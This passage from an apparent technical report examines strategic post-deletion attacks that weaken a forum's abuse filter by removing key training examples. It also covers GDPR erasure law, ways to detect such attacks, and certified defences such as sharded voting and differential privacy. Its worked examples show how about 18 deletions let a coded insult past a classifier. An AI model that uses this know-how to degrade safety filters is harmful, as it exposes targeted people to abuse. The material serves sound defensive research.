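| With unlimited queries to the adversary's classifier | 40% | 38% |

Guessing scored about 48% when there were no decoys. Adding any harmless posts makes the damaging ones rarer and harder to find, but that can't explain most of the fall in score. One random decoy per damaging post lowered the score by only 7 points, compared with about 30 for one well-chosen decoy.

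The service needs some access to the adversary's classifier to choose decoys that well. Fallait Pas Supprimer posted its finds publicly, but a blackmailer might not. The test relied on crowdworkers to judge which tweets were damaging, and it assumed that every tweet still online was harmless. An adversary could volunteer its own posts and ignore them when the service used them as decoys, and the defence fails if adversarial volunteers outnumber genuine ones.

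In this game, deleting a post adds it to the training data for the adversary's classifier. Each decoy is therefore a new example, correctly labeled unless a crowdworker makes a mistake. The decoys are harmless posts that look damaging, and training on them made the classifier less likely to flag posts as damaging. It kept its precision but missed many more of the damaging posts.

The platform's own abuse filter may also lose the deleted decoys from its training data. Minaei and colleagues observed that the chosen decoys typically seemed to contain sensitive words without being damaging. Retraining the filter without such posts could make it hide more harmless ones. Minaei and colleagues didn't test this, but a privacy service could unintentionally do some of the same damage as a deletion attack.

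### Should an operator refuse strategic withdrawals?

An operator who suspects an attack might want to keep the posts in the training data and refuse to withdraw them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some withdrawals make an abuse filter worse at protecting people.
2. The operator can tell which withdrawals people chose for that purpose.
3. Refusing them would keep the filter working, and no milder measure would do so.
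4. People who withdraw posts for that purpose lose their claim to have them removed.

The first premise is the strongest. If 18 deletions let the coded insult past the classifier, the people it targets have to read it, and they had no say in the deletions. A film fan who gets worse recommendations has much less to complain about. *Data Leverage*, which generally favours giving the public more power over technology companies, warns that poisoning a system that blocks hate speech could cause harm. A strike that weakened the system would raise the same concern.

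The people a weak filter would fail to protect don't all have the same interests. Someone who has been harassed may need to delete old posts that reveal where they live or work. A rule that made deletion harder in order to protect the filter could leave that person less safe.

The second premise is much weaker, because the ashamed members and the saboteurs delete the same comments, and the operator can't see why. A service like the one Minaei and colleagues propose would look even more suspicious, since it coordinates deletions across many accounts and uses a model to choose them. The operator also has a conflict of interest, because it could deprive its users of leverage by calling any strike an attack.

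Investigating why people delete their posts could also put them at risk. To decide which deletions were suspicious, an operator would have to examine what people had tried to remove and perhaps ask them why. The resulting list could be used for blackmail.

As for the third premise, keeping the posts would preserve the evidence the filter learned from, but the operator could often find or write other examples of the same insult. It could also keep a hidden copy for training, as Discord's policy allows. A hidden copy might satisfy someone who was embarrassed by the post, but not someone who objects to the training itself, as many of the artists protesting against Meta did.

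Privacy law poses a problem for the fourth premise. Article 12(5) of the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly repetitive ones, or to charge a reasonable fee for them, but the organisation has to prove that a request meets this test. A strategic motive doesn't make a request unfounded if one of the grounds for erasure applies. A single request covering 415 posts isn't obviously excessive either, if the person wrote them all.

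Intent may still matter. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word "excessive" in a similar rule about complaints to data protection authorities. It held that an authority can't treat complaints as excessive because of their number alone and must show an abusive intention. If courts apply the same test to erasure requests, an organiser who publicly urged people to cripple an abuse filter would have given the operator some evidence of that intention. The operator would find it much harder to refuse a request from someone who said nothing, or who took part mainly to stop a company from using their writing.

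The GDPR also lets people object to the use of their posts in a way that depends less on motive. When an operator relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent, a person can object under Article 21, and the operator may keep using the posts only if it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests. Protecting other members from abuse could be such a ground, but the operator would have to show why it needed these particular posts. That would be easier for the last few examples of a coded insult than for one of 200 copies of a common one. Article 17 also exempts research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair, but a forum's everyday spam filter probably wouldn't qualify.

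These rules cover formal requests about personal data in the EU. When someone simply presses a delete button, much depends on what the operator has promised. If the forum tells members that deleting a post removes it from future training, it can't fairly make an exception when a deletion is inconvenient. An operator that wants to keep reported abuse for its filter should tell people before they post, including how long it will keep it. It could then apply the same rule to saboteurs, protesters and people who are merely embarrassed, without guessing their motives.

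## Detecting strategic deletion

Suppose the forum's moderators notice that the coded insult is getting through again, a few weeks after the last retraining. Before they accuse anyone, they need to know whether the filter got worse, whether deletions caused the decline, and whether someone made those deletions for that purpose. They can answer the first two questions with good test data and some extra retraining. The third is much harder to answer because the same deletions can have innocent causes.

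### Did the filter get worse?

To compare two versions of a filter, the operator needs a test set that stays the same. If the test posts come from the live forum, members can delete those too, and the results may be misleading, as with the vaccine tweets. The operator can prevent this by writing its own test posts, paying people to write them, or using posts it has permission to keep. Posts written for a test may be easier to classify than real abuse, so a mixture of written and real posts is probably best.

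An operator who checks only overall accuracy on a fixed test set can miss strategic deletion. Suppose the test set has 2,000 comments in the same proportions as the training set, so 20 of the abusive ones contain the coded insult. The filter originally catches 18 of those 20. After someone deletes 18 training comments and the operator retrains the filter, it catches 8. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

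| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 1,840 | 1,830 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Abusive comments with the insult caught, out of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Share of those caught | 90% | 40% |

Testing both versions of the classifier on the same comments is a much more sensitive way to detect a half-point drop in accuracy than testing each on a different sample, because the operator can look at just the decisions that changed. Here ten changed, all from right to wrong. If a change in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all ten going from right to wrong would be 1 in 1,024. With a different random sample of 2,000 comments for each version, chance alone would produce a gap of at least half a point more than half the time.

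The subgroup result is clearer still, but the operator has to think of the subgroup in advance. A new insult that no moderator has recognised won't have its own test set. Small subgroups also give coarse results. With 20 test comments, each one changes the score by five percentage points, so the operator can see a collapse but not a modest decline.

Comparing scores as well as decisions helps with both problems. In the Naive Bayes filter, the 18 deletions lower the score of every comment containing the insult by 1.94, including comments that the filter still blocks, and hardly affect the rest. The operator could run both versions of the filter on last month's posts and sort them by how much their scores changed. Those containing the insult would rank at the top, even if nobody had labelled them or knew what the word meant. This proposal is reasonable but has not been evaluated, and on a working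 forum new training posts would also shift scores. Scores also matter because the attack by Qian and colleagues distorts a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels.

The operator should make these comparisons before replacing the old version with the new one. A single overall figure is a poor basis for deciding whether to make the switch. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026), for example, defines the harm done by a deletion as the drop in a detector's F1 score, which would barely change if a text classifier got worse only at recognizing one rare insult.

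### Did the deletions cause it?

The filter could get weaker between two retrainings because the forum gains posts, moderators revise the rules or members invent new words. To isolate the effect of the deletions, the operator can train two models with the same settings, one on the current posts and one on the current posts plus the deleted ones. Any difference between the models beyond the random variation in training comes from the deletions.

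The operator also needs to know whether losing any 18 posts would have done the same harm. To find out, it trains a control model with the deleted posts restored and 18 randomly chosen posts removed. In the forum example, the control model would usually still block the new comment, while the model trained after the actual deletions lets it through. If most of the deleted posts were abusive, the control should lose the same number of abusive posts, so that both training sets have the same balance of classes.

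A single control could do unusually well or badly by chance, so the operator should train several. If the operator trains 99 and the real deletions were also random, the real model has a 1% chance of doing worse than all of them. A hundred retrainings take little compute for a filter that counts words but a lot for a fine-tuned language model, which may also change its predictions when retrained on identical data.

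The operator therefore has to measure how much retraining alone changes the results. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures how well a model has forgotten data by comparing it with a model retrained without that data, and sets its tolerances by how much independent retraining runs differ. The procedure certified a result in 15 of 45 cases and abstained in the rest. An operator's test should also allow for an inconclusive result.

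Researchers already use random deletion as a control when they study unlearning. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) removes 10% of the data at random, by class or by a worst-case ranking, and compares the results with full retraining. In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) planted items in networks, such as research papers linked by citations, trained a classifier on the data and then used approximate unlearning to remove the planted items. On one citation network, unlearning lowered accuracy from 74% to 21%. In a control run without planted items, it lowered accuracy only from 74% to 72%.

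Zhang and colleagues also designed the planted items so that unlearning anything else would do little harm. Without that precaution, unlearning a random harmless item lowered the classifier's F1 score on the same network from 0.74 to 0.65, but with it the score stayed at 0.73. An operator who tested a few random deletions in advance would therefore find nothing wrong. Such controls can't rule out an attack that hasn't been triggered yet, though they can help explain damage that has already happened.

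The operator can put deleted posts back only if it still has them and is allowed to use them. Training a comparison model on a post uses the post, so it may conflict with an erasure request, and someone who objected to training has presumably objected to this as well. The operator could run the comparison before it completes the erasure, but the duty to erase "without undue delay" leaves little time. The test is easier to justify for posts that members knew the operator would keep, such as reported abuse.

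Keeping both versions of a model also creates a privacy risk. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested whether someone with a list of candidate records could compare a model before and after a batch of 250 deletions and work out which records had been deleted. Given one deleted record and one other, the comparison identified the deleted one 89% to 98% of the time. When false identifications were limited to one per 1,000 undeleted records, it still found 11% to 36% of the deleted ones. The operator should therefore keep the old model and the comparison private.

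### Were the deleted posts unusual?

If the deletions did the damage, the operator can test whether they look random. Take the simplest case, in which 18 of the forum's 2,000 posts leave and all 18 come from the 20 abusive posts containing the insult. If every post were equally likely to leave, the hypergeometric distribution would give the probability of this. For *N* posts, of which *K* are in the group of interest and *d* leave, the probability that exactly *x* of those leaving come from the group is

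P(*x*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *d* − *x*) / C(*N*, *d*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Here *N* is 2,000, *K* is 20, and *d* and *x* are both 18. The middle term is 1, since there is only one way to choose no other posts, which leaves

C(20, 18) / C(2000, 18) = 190 / (3.8 × 10⁴³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴²

Taking the deletions one at a time gives the same answer. The first has a 20 in 2,000 chance of hitting the group, the next 19 in 1,999, and so on down to 3 in 1,983.

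On a real forum, other people delete posts too. Suppose users delete 400 posts between retrainings, including the 18. If those 400 were chosen at random, they would include about four of the 20, and the chance of including 18 or more would be about one in 40 billion.

The operator probably didn't know which word to test, though, and testing every word will make some look targeted by chance. When 400 of 2,000 posts are deleted at random, a term that appears in 20 posts has about a 1 in 400 chance of losing at least ten of them. Among 5,000 such terms, about a dozen would lose that many without any attack. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, a standard correction divides that 1% by the number of tests, which allows two in a million for each term. Losing ten posts out of 20 is not significant at that threshold, although losing 18 easily is.

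The operator can also check whether the deleted posts were unusually influential by adding up their estimated influence on the fixed test set and comparing the total with totals for random groups of the same size. This could miss the coded-insult attack, because each of the 20 posts has little influence while the other 19 remain. Retraining without the whole group is more reliable. The test could also flag innocent people, since unusual posts tend to be influential and may also be the ones their authors regret.

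Deletions can also suggest an attack if they come from one account or a group of linked accounts, or if they happen within a few hours. AIhub's *Does federated unlearning in AI improve data privacy* (2026) recommends similar checks for federated learning, where the data stays on contributors' devices, including validating where requests come from and looking for repeated or suspicious ones. All of these proposals are reasonable and build on ordinary statistics and security practice, but they don't come with measured error rates for deletion attacks on text classifiers.

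### Why a tiny probability doesn't prove intent

The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁴² is the probability of the pattern if people deleted posts at random, not the probability that the members are innocent. Cianfarani and Cohen warn against expecting random deletions, because people's requests will depend on what they want and whom they know, as well as on the data. Chance was therefore not a very likely explanation even before the calculation ruled it out.

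Suppose one member wrote all 18 posts and then closed their account, which deleted everything they had posted. If 10% of members closed their accounts over the same period, the chance that this member would be among them is 10%. The calculation for posts treated this one decision as 18 independent ones.

Counting accounts instead of posts fixes that mistake but not the larger problem that ordinary deletions can look just like an attack. Several friends who share the insult might leave together after an argument. Moderators might learn what the word means and remove every example in an afternoon. Or a newspaper might explain the word to its readers, and the members who had used it might delete their posts out of embarrassment. In each case, influential posts with the same word and label would disappear at about the same time, often from connected accounts.

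The operator can rule out moderation by checking which posts it removed itself. To tell regret from sabotage, it would need evidence from outside the deletion data, such as messages in which members plan the damage. The posts people leave up may help a little. Someone ashamed of being abusive would probably delete other abusive comments too, while a saboteur wouldn't need to. But someone embarrassed only by that word would look like a saboteur, and a careful saboteur could delete a few extra posts as cover.

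### False alarms and slow campaigns

If attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a test catches every attack. Suppose that most of the posts containing some term disappear on 51 occasions, 50 times for innocent reasons and once because of an attack. A test that flags every occasion raises 50 false alarms. These numbers are invented, since nobody appears to know how often deletion attacks happen, but innocent causes are common enough that the operator should expect many false alarms. An alarm is a good reason to retest the filter on the term, but not to suspend anyone.

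Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make slow campaigns easier to hide. Suppose 40 of the forum's 2,000 posts are deleted each month, always including two of the 20 abusive posts that contain the insult. In the first month, random deletion would remove at least two of the 20 about 6% of the time. By the start of the eighth month only six are left, and the chance of losing at least two of them is still nearly 1%. No month comes close to the threshold of two in a million, but after eight months 16 of the 20 posts are gone and the comment gets through.

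The operator can detect the campaign by looking at all eight months together. The probability that random deletion would remove at least 16 of the 20 is less than one in a billion. This test requires counts from many retrainings, so the operator must have kept a record of deleted posts.

Tests of the filter can also miss gradual deletion. The first two deletions lower the comment's score by only 0.10, which an operator could easily attribute to new training posts. The operator should therefore compare each new version with a much older one as well as with its immediate predecessor. However, language changes over eight months, so the older version may be worse for unrelated reasons.

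### Published detectors of malicious requests

Most published work on detection deals with requests to unlearn data, often altered data, rather than with people deleting their own genuine posts. *FedMUA* (2025) presents an attack and a defence for federated learning. The attackers ask the system to forget altered versions of influential examples, so that it misclassifies chosen targets. The defence treats participants' updates as malicious if their size is above the upper quartile, and shrinks them, to a tenth of their size in the strongest version tested.

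The table shows how often the attack succeeded when two participants were malicious. The figures without the defence are averages over two unlearning methods and four ways of combining updates.

| Data | Attack success without the defence | With the strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 91% | 35% |
| Handwritten digits | 84% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 93% | 58% |

The two existing defences that *FedMUA* tried did worse. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data, left the attack succeeding 65% of the time even when 90% of the examples were manipulated. An anomaly detector reduced the attack's success by only 20% on average.

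These figures measure how much harm remained, not how often the defence flagged the right participant. The rule as described would flag roughly a quarter of the updates in every round, even with no attack, because about a quarter of any set of values lies above the upper quartile. Shrinking an honest participant's update may do little harm, but accusing that person of sabotage would harm them. The method also depends on malicious updates being unusually large. A forum that retrains from scratch receives no updates from participants, and each of the 18 deleted posts could be ordinary.

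Other detectors check whether the submitted data is genuine. Huang and colleagues tried such checks on images, and small alterations often defeated them. A real post would easily pass the equivalent check for text. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites the attack by Arazzi and colleagues, which withdraws only unaltered data, to show why inspecting a request may not be enough. Under its proposal, people who ask a language model to forget someone give only a name, and the system works out what to remove. This stops them from submitting manipulated text, but a forum member who can delete posts still chooses exactly which ones to remove.

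*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews attacks of this kind on language models and other systems. It describes an attacker who uses only the legitimate request interface and causes harm through unlearning that the operator carries out properly. A plain deletion attack fits that description. There appear to be no published figures on how often a detector would catch such an attack on a text classifier, or how many ordinary users it would flag.

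### What the operator can still test after erasure

Once the operator has erased the deleted posts, it can't put them back into the training set or estimate their influence. It also can't find out what they had in common unless it recorded their topics and labels beforehand. It could still train control models by removing random posts from what remains, but it would have no model with the deleted posts restored to compare them with.

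It can still run the old and new filters on the fixed test set if it is allowed to keep the old filter. This would show that the new filter is worse at catching the insult, but not that the deletions caused the decline.

A simple filter such as Naive Bayes may preserve more evidence of deletion, because the forum could compare its old word counts with the new ones. If the number of abusive comments containing the insult fell from 20 to 2 and no new posts had arrived, the forum would know that 18 had been deleted, even without the texts or their authors' names. New posts would make the number of deletions uncertain, because 18 deletions and five additions change the count by the same amount as 13 deletions. A fine-tuned language model has no table of counts to compare. The more an old model reveals about deleted posts, the harder it is to argue that the operator has really erased them.

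## Limiting the damage and accounting for it

If an operator investigates only after the filter has got worse, the evidence may have been deleted along with the posts. The operator can instead limit in advance how much damage a given number of deletions can do. Some of these limits are proven, but they tend to reduce accuracy, and much of the lost accuracy is on rare terms like the coded insult.

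### How far deletions can move a regularised model

Regularised logistic regression has a built-in limit, because the penalty on large weights holds the model in place. Training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of post *i*'s loss at the best weights θ, and let *L* be the greatest length any post's gradient can have. At the best weights, the pulls of the posts and the penalty cancel:

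(1/*n*) Σ *g*ᵢ + λθ = 0

An average of gradients can't be longer than *L*, so λθ can't be either.

Now a set *R* of *k* posts leaves. At the old weights, the slope of the quantity that retraining minimises is

−(*k*λθ + Σ *g*ᵢ) / (*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs over the removed posts only. Each of the two terms in the first bracket has length at most *kL*, so the slope is at most 2*kL*/(*n* − *k*). The penalty makes the slope grow by at least λ for every unit of distance from the new best weights. The old weights therefore can't be far from the new ones:

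‖θ(*D*) − θ(*D* − *R*)‖ ≤ 2*kL* / (λ(*n* − *k*))

The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved is nearly the same, with *n* in place of *n* − *k*.

If the operator scales every text's vector of word counts to a length of at most 1, then *L* is 1 and no score can move further than the weights do. With 100,000 posts, 100 deletions and λ = 0.01, no score moves by more than about 0.20. If the filter puts a comment's probability of abuse above 55% or below 45%, deleting any 100 posts will not change the comment's class. With λ = 0.0001, the limit is about 20, which is useless because it does not rule out even a comment rated 99.9999998% likely to be abusive getting through.

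The stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also stops the filter from learning rare words. By the same reasoning, a word that appears in *m* posts can't have a weight above *m*/(λ*n*). For an insult in 20 of the 100,000 posts, that limit is 0.02 with the strong penalty and 2 with the weak one. Under the strong penalty, deleting those 20 posts does almost no harm because the filter learned almost nothing from them.

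The formula covers every possible training set, so its limit is looser than necessary for most of them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit for one model and dataset. The method follows the training step by step and computes the range of weights that could result if up to a given number of examples were missing. A prediction is "certified stable" if every set of weights in the final range gives the same answer, and "certified correct" if that answer is also right. The method also works on neural networks.

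Sosnin and colleagues compared several kinds of tampering on 3,000 artificial points and got the tightest limits for removal. But tight limits can be slow to calculate. In a test with 128 points and one flipped label, one calculation took about two seconds and gave weight ranges with a total width of 340. The most precise version narrowed the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

### Certificates from a vote

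Another way to get a certificate is to train many small classifiers and combine their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, or shards, and trains one classifier on each. Deleting a post changes only one shard, so it can change at most one vote.

If the winning class has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The result is therefore safe against (*a* − *b*)/2 deletions, rounded down, with a small adjustment for how the system breaks ties. This holds no matter who chooses the deletions or how much they know. Suppose 101 shards vote 70 to 31 to block a comment. After 19 deletions the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the forum still blocks the comment. A twentieth deletion could make it 50 to 51 and let the comment through.

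The proof requires that a deletion leave all the other shards unchanged. A post's shard must therefore depend only on the post itself, for instance on a number that a fixed formula (a hash function) calculates from its text. If the forum assigned posts to shards in order of arrival, one deletion could shift every later post to another shard. Training must also give the same result each time, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard's examples and fix the random seed.

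The drawback is that each classifier sees very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The last column of the table gives the number of deletions or additions after which the method provably still labels at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Shards | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
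| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More shards allow a bigger margin in principle, but on the two harder collections they weakened the classifiers so much that accuracy and certificates both got worse.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced a successor, Finite Aggregation, which trains its classifiers on overlapping combinations of smaller parts. There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of bad changes roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If this is true, Finite Aggregation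 and its predecessor are within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as the classifiers in the vote learn from as few examples as possible.

Some operators may already have most of what they need for such a vote. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure to make exact unlearning faster. Its method, SISA, retrains only the classifier for the shard that contained the deleted item, starting from a version saved before the item was added. With 20 shards, it handled a small batch of requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network cut the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two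 points, and an abuse filter could also start from a pretrained language model.

Sharding can make ordinary deletion more harmful, though. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, random deletions made a SISA system with three shards steadily worse but barely affected a fully retrained model.

For rare terms, the vote may certify a wrong decision as stable. If the forum splits its 2,000 comments into 101 shards, each holds about 20 comments, and the 20 abusive comments with the coded insult reach about 18 shards. At least 81 classifiers would then be trained without any example of the word used as an insult. They would vote to let the friendly-sounding comment through, and the margin would be large enough to certify that decision.

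With five shards, the filter can still learn the word. Suppose each shard gets four of the 20 abusive comments, and one shard also gets the acceptable comment. If the rest of the new comment again adds −1.0, four Naive Bayes classifiers vote to block it and one votes to let it through. The certificate guarantees this decision against only one deletion. Overturning it actually takes six, because the attacker has to change two votes and each takes three deletions. The original filter had no certificate, but the attacker had to delete 16 comments to get the new one through. In this example, sharding adds a guarantee but makes the decision easier to overturn.

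### Assigning shards by author

A certificate against 19 deletions doesn't help much if one person has written 40 posts. Random assignment would spread those posts across about 33 of the 101 shards. The forum can avoid this by assigning posts to shards by author account instead of by text, which puts all 40 in the same shard. The 70-to-31 vote is then safe even if any 19 authors delete all their posts. This also saves work, because closing an account affects only one classifier.

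But each author's posts are now used to train only one classifier. In the hate speech dataset where a single user wrote nearly all the racist tweets, 100 of the 101 classifiers would have been trained on almost no examples of racism. That user's departure would do the vote little harm, because their tweets had little influence on it to begin with.

Fake accounts weaken the guarantee further, because it counts accounts rather than people. An attacker with 200 accounts would have posts in about 87 shards. Two dozen accounts would typically reach 21, enough to exceed a certificate of 19. If the attacker can predict which shard an account will go to, 20 well-chosen accounts are enough. A secret key in the hash function prevents that choice but doesn't stop someone from creating more accounts. The forum could also put accounts that share a phone number in the same shard, or leave new accounts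 out of the training data. Neither measure would stop an operator like those in the Twitter trend attacks, who used real people's accounts.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record, usually by adding random noise. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one post, and any set *W* of possible models,

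Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *W*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *W*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. When δ is zero, applying the formula once for each of *k* deleted posts gives a factor of e^(*k*ε).

With ε = 0.1, 18 deletions can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^1.8, or about 6. If the forum's filter had a 5% chance of letting a comment through, the deletions could raise that to about 30% at most. With ε = 1, the factor is about 66 million, so the guarantee provides no practical protection. Huang and Canonne note in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) that deployed systems commonly use values of ε much larger than 1.

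Strong protection again makes rare terms hard to learn. Suppose a filter trained without the 20 abusive comments catches the coded insult 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, training on all 20 could raise that to at most 37%. The loss is smaller for common insults, but Huang and Canonne point out that a private model typically needs more data to reach the same accuracy as a non-private one.

Differential privacy also doesn't replace deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that the technique leaves every post with a small influence on the model, whereas an unlearned post should have none. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence, but then the model couldn't learn anything.

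### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of training examples that can be deleted while the model's average loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. The loss must stay within that limit whichever examples are deleted.

One of their examples is a model that estimates the average of fair coin tosses, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Suppose it starts with 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. Deleting 100 tosses at random keeps the estimate close to the true value of 0.5, but deleting 100 heads lowers it to 400/900, or 0.44. With squared error as the loss, the excess reaches 0.01 when the estimate is off by 0.1, which takes deleting 167 heads. Exact retraining can't prevent this, because it correctly computes the average of a biased sample. Sekhari and colleagues prove that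 for some learning problems no method can tolerate the deletion of more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with full access to the remaining data.

They also compare two ways of unlearning for convex losses, such as logistic regression's. With *n* examples and *d* weights, methods based on differential privacy have a deletion capacity proportional to *n*/√*d*, while a method that uses the content of the deleted examples reaches *n*/*d*^¼. For a filter with 10,000 word weights, the second capacity is about ten times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second method has to store some statistics about the training data. Huang and Canonne prove that methods that store only the model can't improve on the *n*/√*d* rate, and they warn that stored statistics can expose the data in a breach.

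These results concern average loss, so they say little about a term as rare as the coded insult.

### Replacing deleted posts with similar ones

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* proposes "healing", in which the operator replaces a deleted example with a similar one. The operator can keep part of the training set in reserve and add the closest match after each deletion. It can also find a "twin" in advance for each example it wants to protect, but this takes much more data.

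In the main test, the operator removed 25 pictures of one class by approximate unlearning, then trained the damaged model further on the remaining data, with or without twins. On CIFAR-10, one unlearning method had cut accuracy to 67%. Further training with twins raised it to 91.4%, compared with 91.0% for retraining from scratch. Most of the repair came from the further training rather than the twins. Adding twins gave the best result in four of six comparisons, and the remaining data alone did best in the other two. In one case from a harder test on handwritten digits, random replacements restored accuracy to 93%, and twins restored it to 88%.

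The method has no guarantee, and it needs a large reserve, which took up 30% of the training data in these tests. The experiments used only images and mainly repaired damage from crude unlearning, which doesn't affect a forum that retrains from scratch. The method also raises an ethical problem that the paper describes as a paradox. A replacement can bring back some of what the deleted example taught the model, and a closer match undoes more of the deletion's effect.

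A reserve of members' posts wouldn't have protected the forum's filter either. If only 20 abusive comments contained the insult and the same few people wrote 18 of them, those people could delete their comments from the reserve too.

### What a small forum can do

The forum can instead write its own examples, which nobody else can withdraw. The table compares this with reweighting, which makes the remaining posts count for more. It shows the score of the new comment containing the coded insult. The filter blocks the comment if its score is above zero.

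| Response to the 18 deletions | Score of the new comment | Score if the last two abusive comments leave too |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | −1.69 |
| Count each remaining abusive comment with the insult ten times | +1.35 | −1.69 |
| Add five abusive examples that the forum owns | +0.39 | +0.10 |

Reweighting restores the original score exactly but makes the filter depend entirely on two comments. Adding five new examples restores less of the score, but the comment stays blocked even if members delete everything abusive they wrote with the word. Adding examples takes little work when the insult is known, but it doesn't help with insults the moderators haven't noticed, and examples written by moderators may not closely resemble real abuse.

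Capping the number of posts per author used in training can make the filter easier to defeat. Suppose six members wrote three of the 18 comments each, and two other people wrote the remaining two examples. Without a cap, at least six people must delete their posts before the filter lets the comment through. If only one comment per author counts, the filter has eight examples instead of 20, the score starts at +0.50, and four people can do it. If one member had written all 18, the capped filter would never have caught the comment. However, a cap reveals the weakness in testing, before anyone deletes anything, while the forum can still look for more examples.

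Batching means applying all deletions at the next scheduled retraining instead of updating the filter after each one. This deprives an adaptive attacker of feedback, but it doesn't hinder someone who has already decided which posts to delete. Its main benefit is that the operator can test the effect of the whole batch before the new filter goes live. The law limits how long a batch can wait by requiring deletion "without undue delay", which Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, take to mean typically a month.

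If the new filter fails its tests, the operator can delay its release, but the old filter still carries the influence of the deleted posts. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) suggests that while up to *k* deletion requests are waiting, a model can keep issuing any prediction with a certificate proving that it wouldn't change if the operator carried out all the requests. The operator could send comments without certified predictions to a moderator.

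Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick if the operator has saved one. *Learn to Unlearn* (2023) describes saved versions as a tool for unlearning, since an operator can return to one trained without the data to be removed. After a deletion attack, rollback instead restores a filter trained on posts that people have withdrawn. That is hard to justify except for posts the forum had the right to keep. A written rule that sends every comment containing the coded insult to a moderator would protect the people the insult targets just as quickly, without using deleted posts.

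### What a deletion record contains

A deletion record is the operator's log of which posts left the training set at each retraining and how the model changed. It should separate deletions from additions, and members' deletions from moderators', and show estimated and measured effects side by side. It should also state the remaining certified budget, which is the number of further deletions that provably can't change a decision.

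This is how the forum might fill one in for the coded insult, assuming that six members made the deletions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Monthly, from scratch |
| Training set before | 1,000 abusive and 1,000 acceptable comments |
| Training set after | 982 abusive and 1,000 acceptable comments |
| Comments added | None |
| Comments that left | 18 deleted by their authors, none by moderators or formal request |
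| Accounts involved | 6, with 3 comments each |
| Term most affected | Coded insult, down from 20 abusive comments to 2 |
| Estimated effect on its weight | −0.86 (effect of one deletion, times 18) |
| Measured effect on its weight | −1.93 |
| Score of the watched comment | From +1.35 to −0.59 |
| Score after removing 18 random comments instead | Usually close to +1.35 |
| Fixed test set, overall accuracy | From 92.0% to 91.5% |
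| Fixed test set, comments with the insult caught | From 18 of 20 to 8 of 20 |
| Certified budget, coded insult | From 15 deletions to 0 |
| Certified budget, common insult | 149 deletions, unchanged |
| Response | Release delayed, five examples added, score now +0.39 |

An operator who recorded only the estimate would have expected the comment to score about +0.5 and stay blocked.

The two budgets come from the word counts, assuming the rest of each comment keeps adding −1.0. The sixteenth deletion lets the comment with the coded insult through, so the budget was 15. It is now zero because no correct decision is left to protect. A complete certificate would also have to allow for changes in the weights of all the other words. A sharded filter would use the vote margin instead.

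The operator should recalculate the budget at each retraining, but also keep the old figure and subtract the deletions made since. Otherwise someone who deletes two posts a month will always appear well within the latest budget. New posts complicate this for sharded filters, because Levine and Feizi's certificate counts additions as well as deletions. On a forum that adds hundreds of posts a month, a certificate of 19 can't cover the difference between January's filter and February's. It guarantees only that removing any 19 posts from February's training set wouldn't have changed February's decision.

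### Keeping records without keeping the posts

The record contains no text or names, but it can still reveal people's identities. If regulars know who used the insult, "6 accounts, with 3 comments each" may be enough to identify them. Replacing small numbers with "under 10" doesn't solve this by itself, because anyone can subtract 18 from 20 to find that two comments remain, and someone who knows the Naive Bayes formula can work out the same number from the score of −0.59. The forum would have to make all the related figures less precise, or restrict access to the exact ones and delete them after a fixed period.

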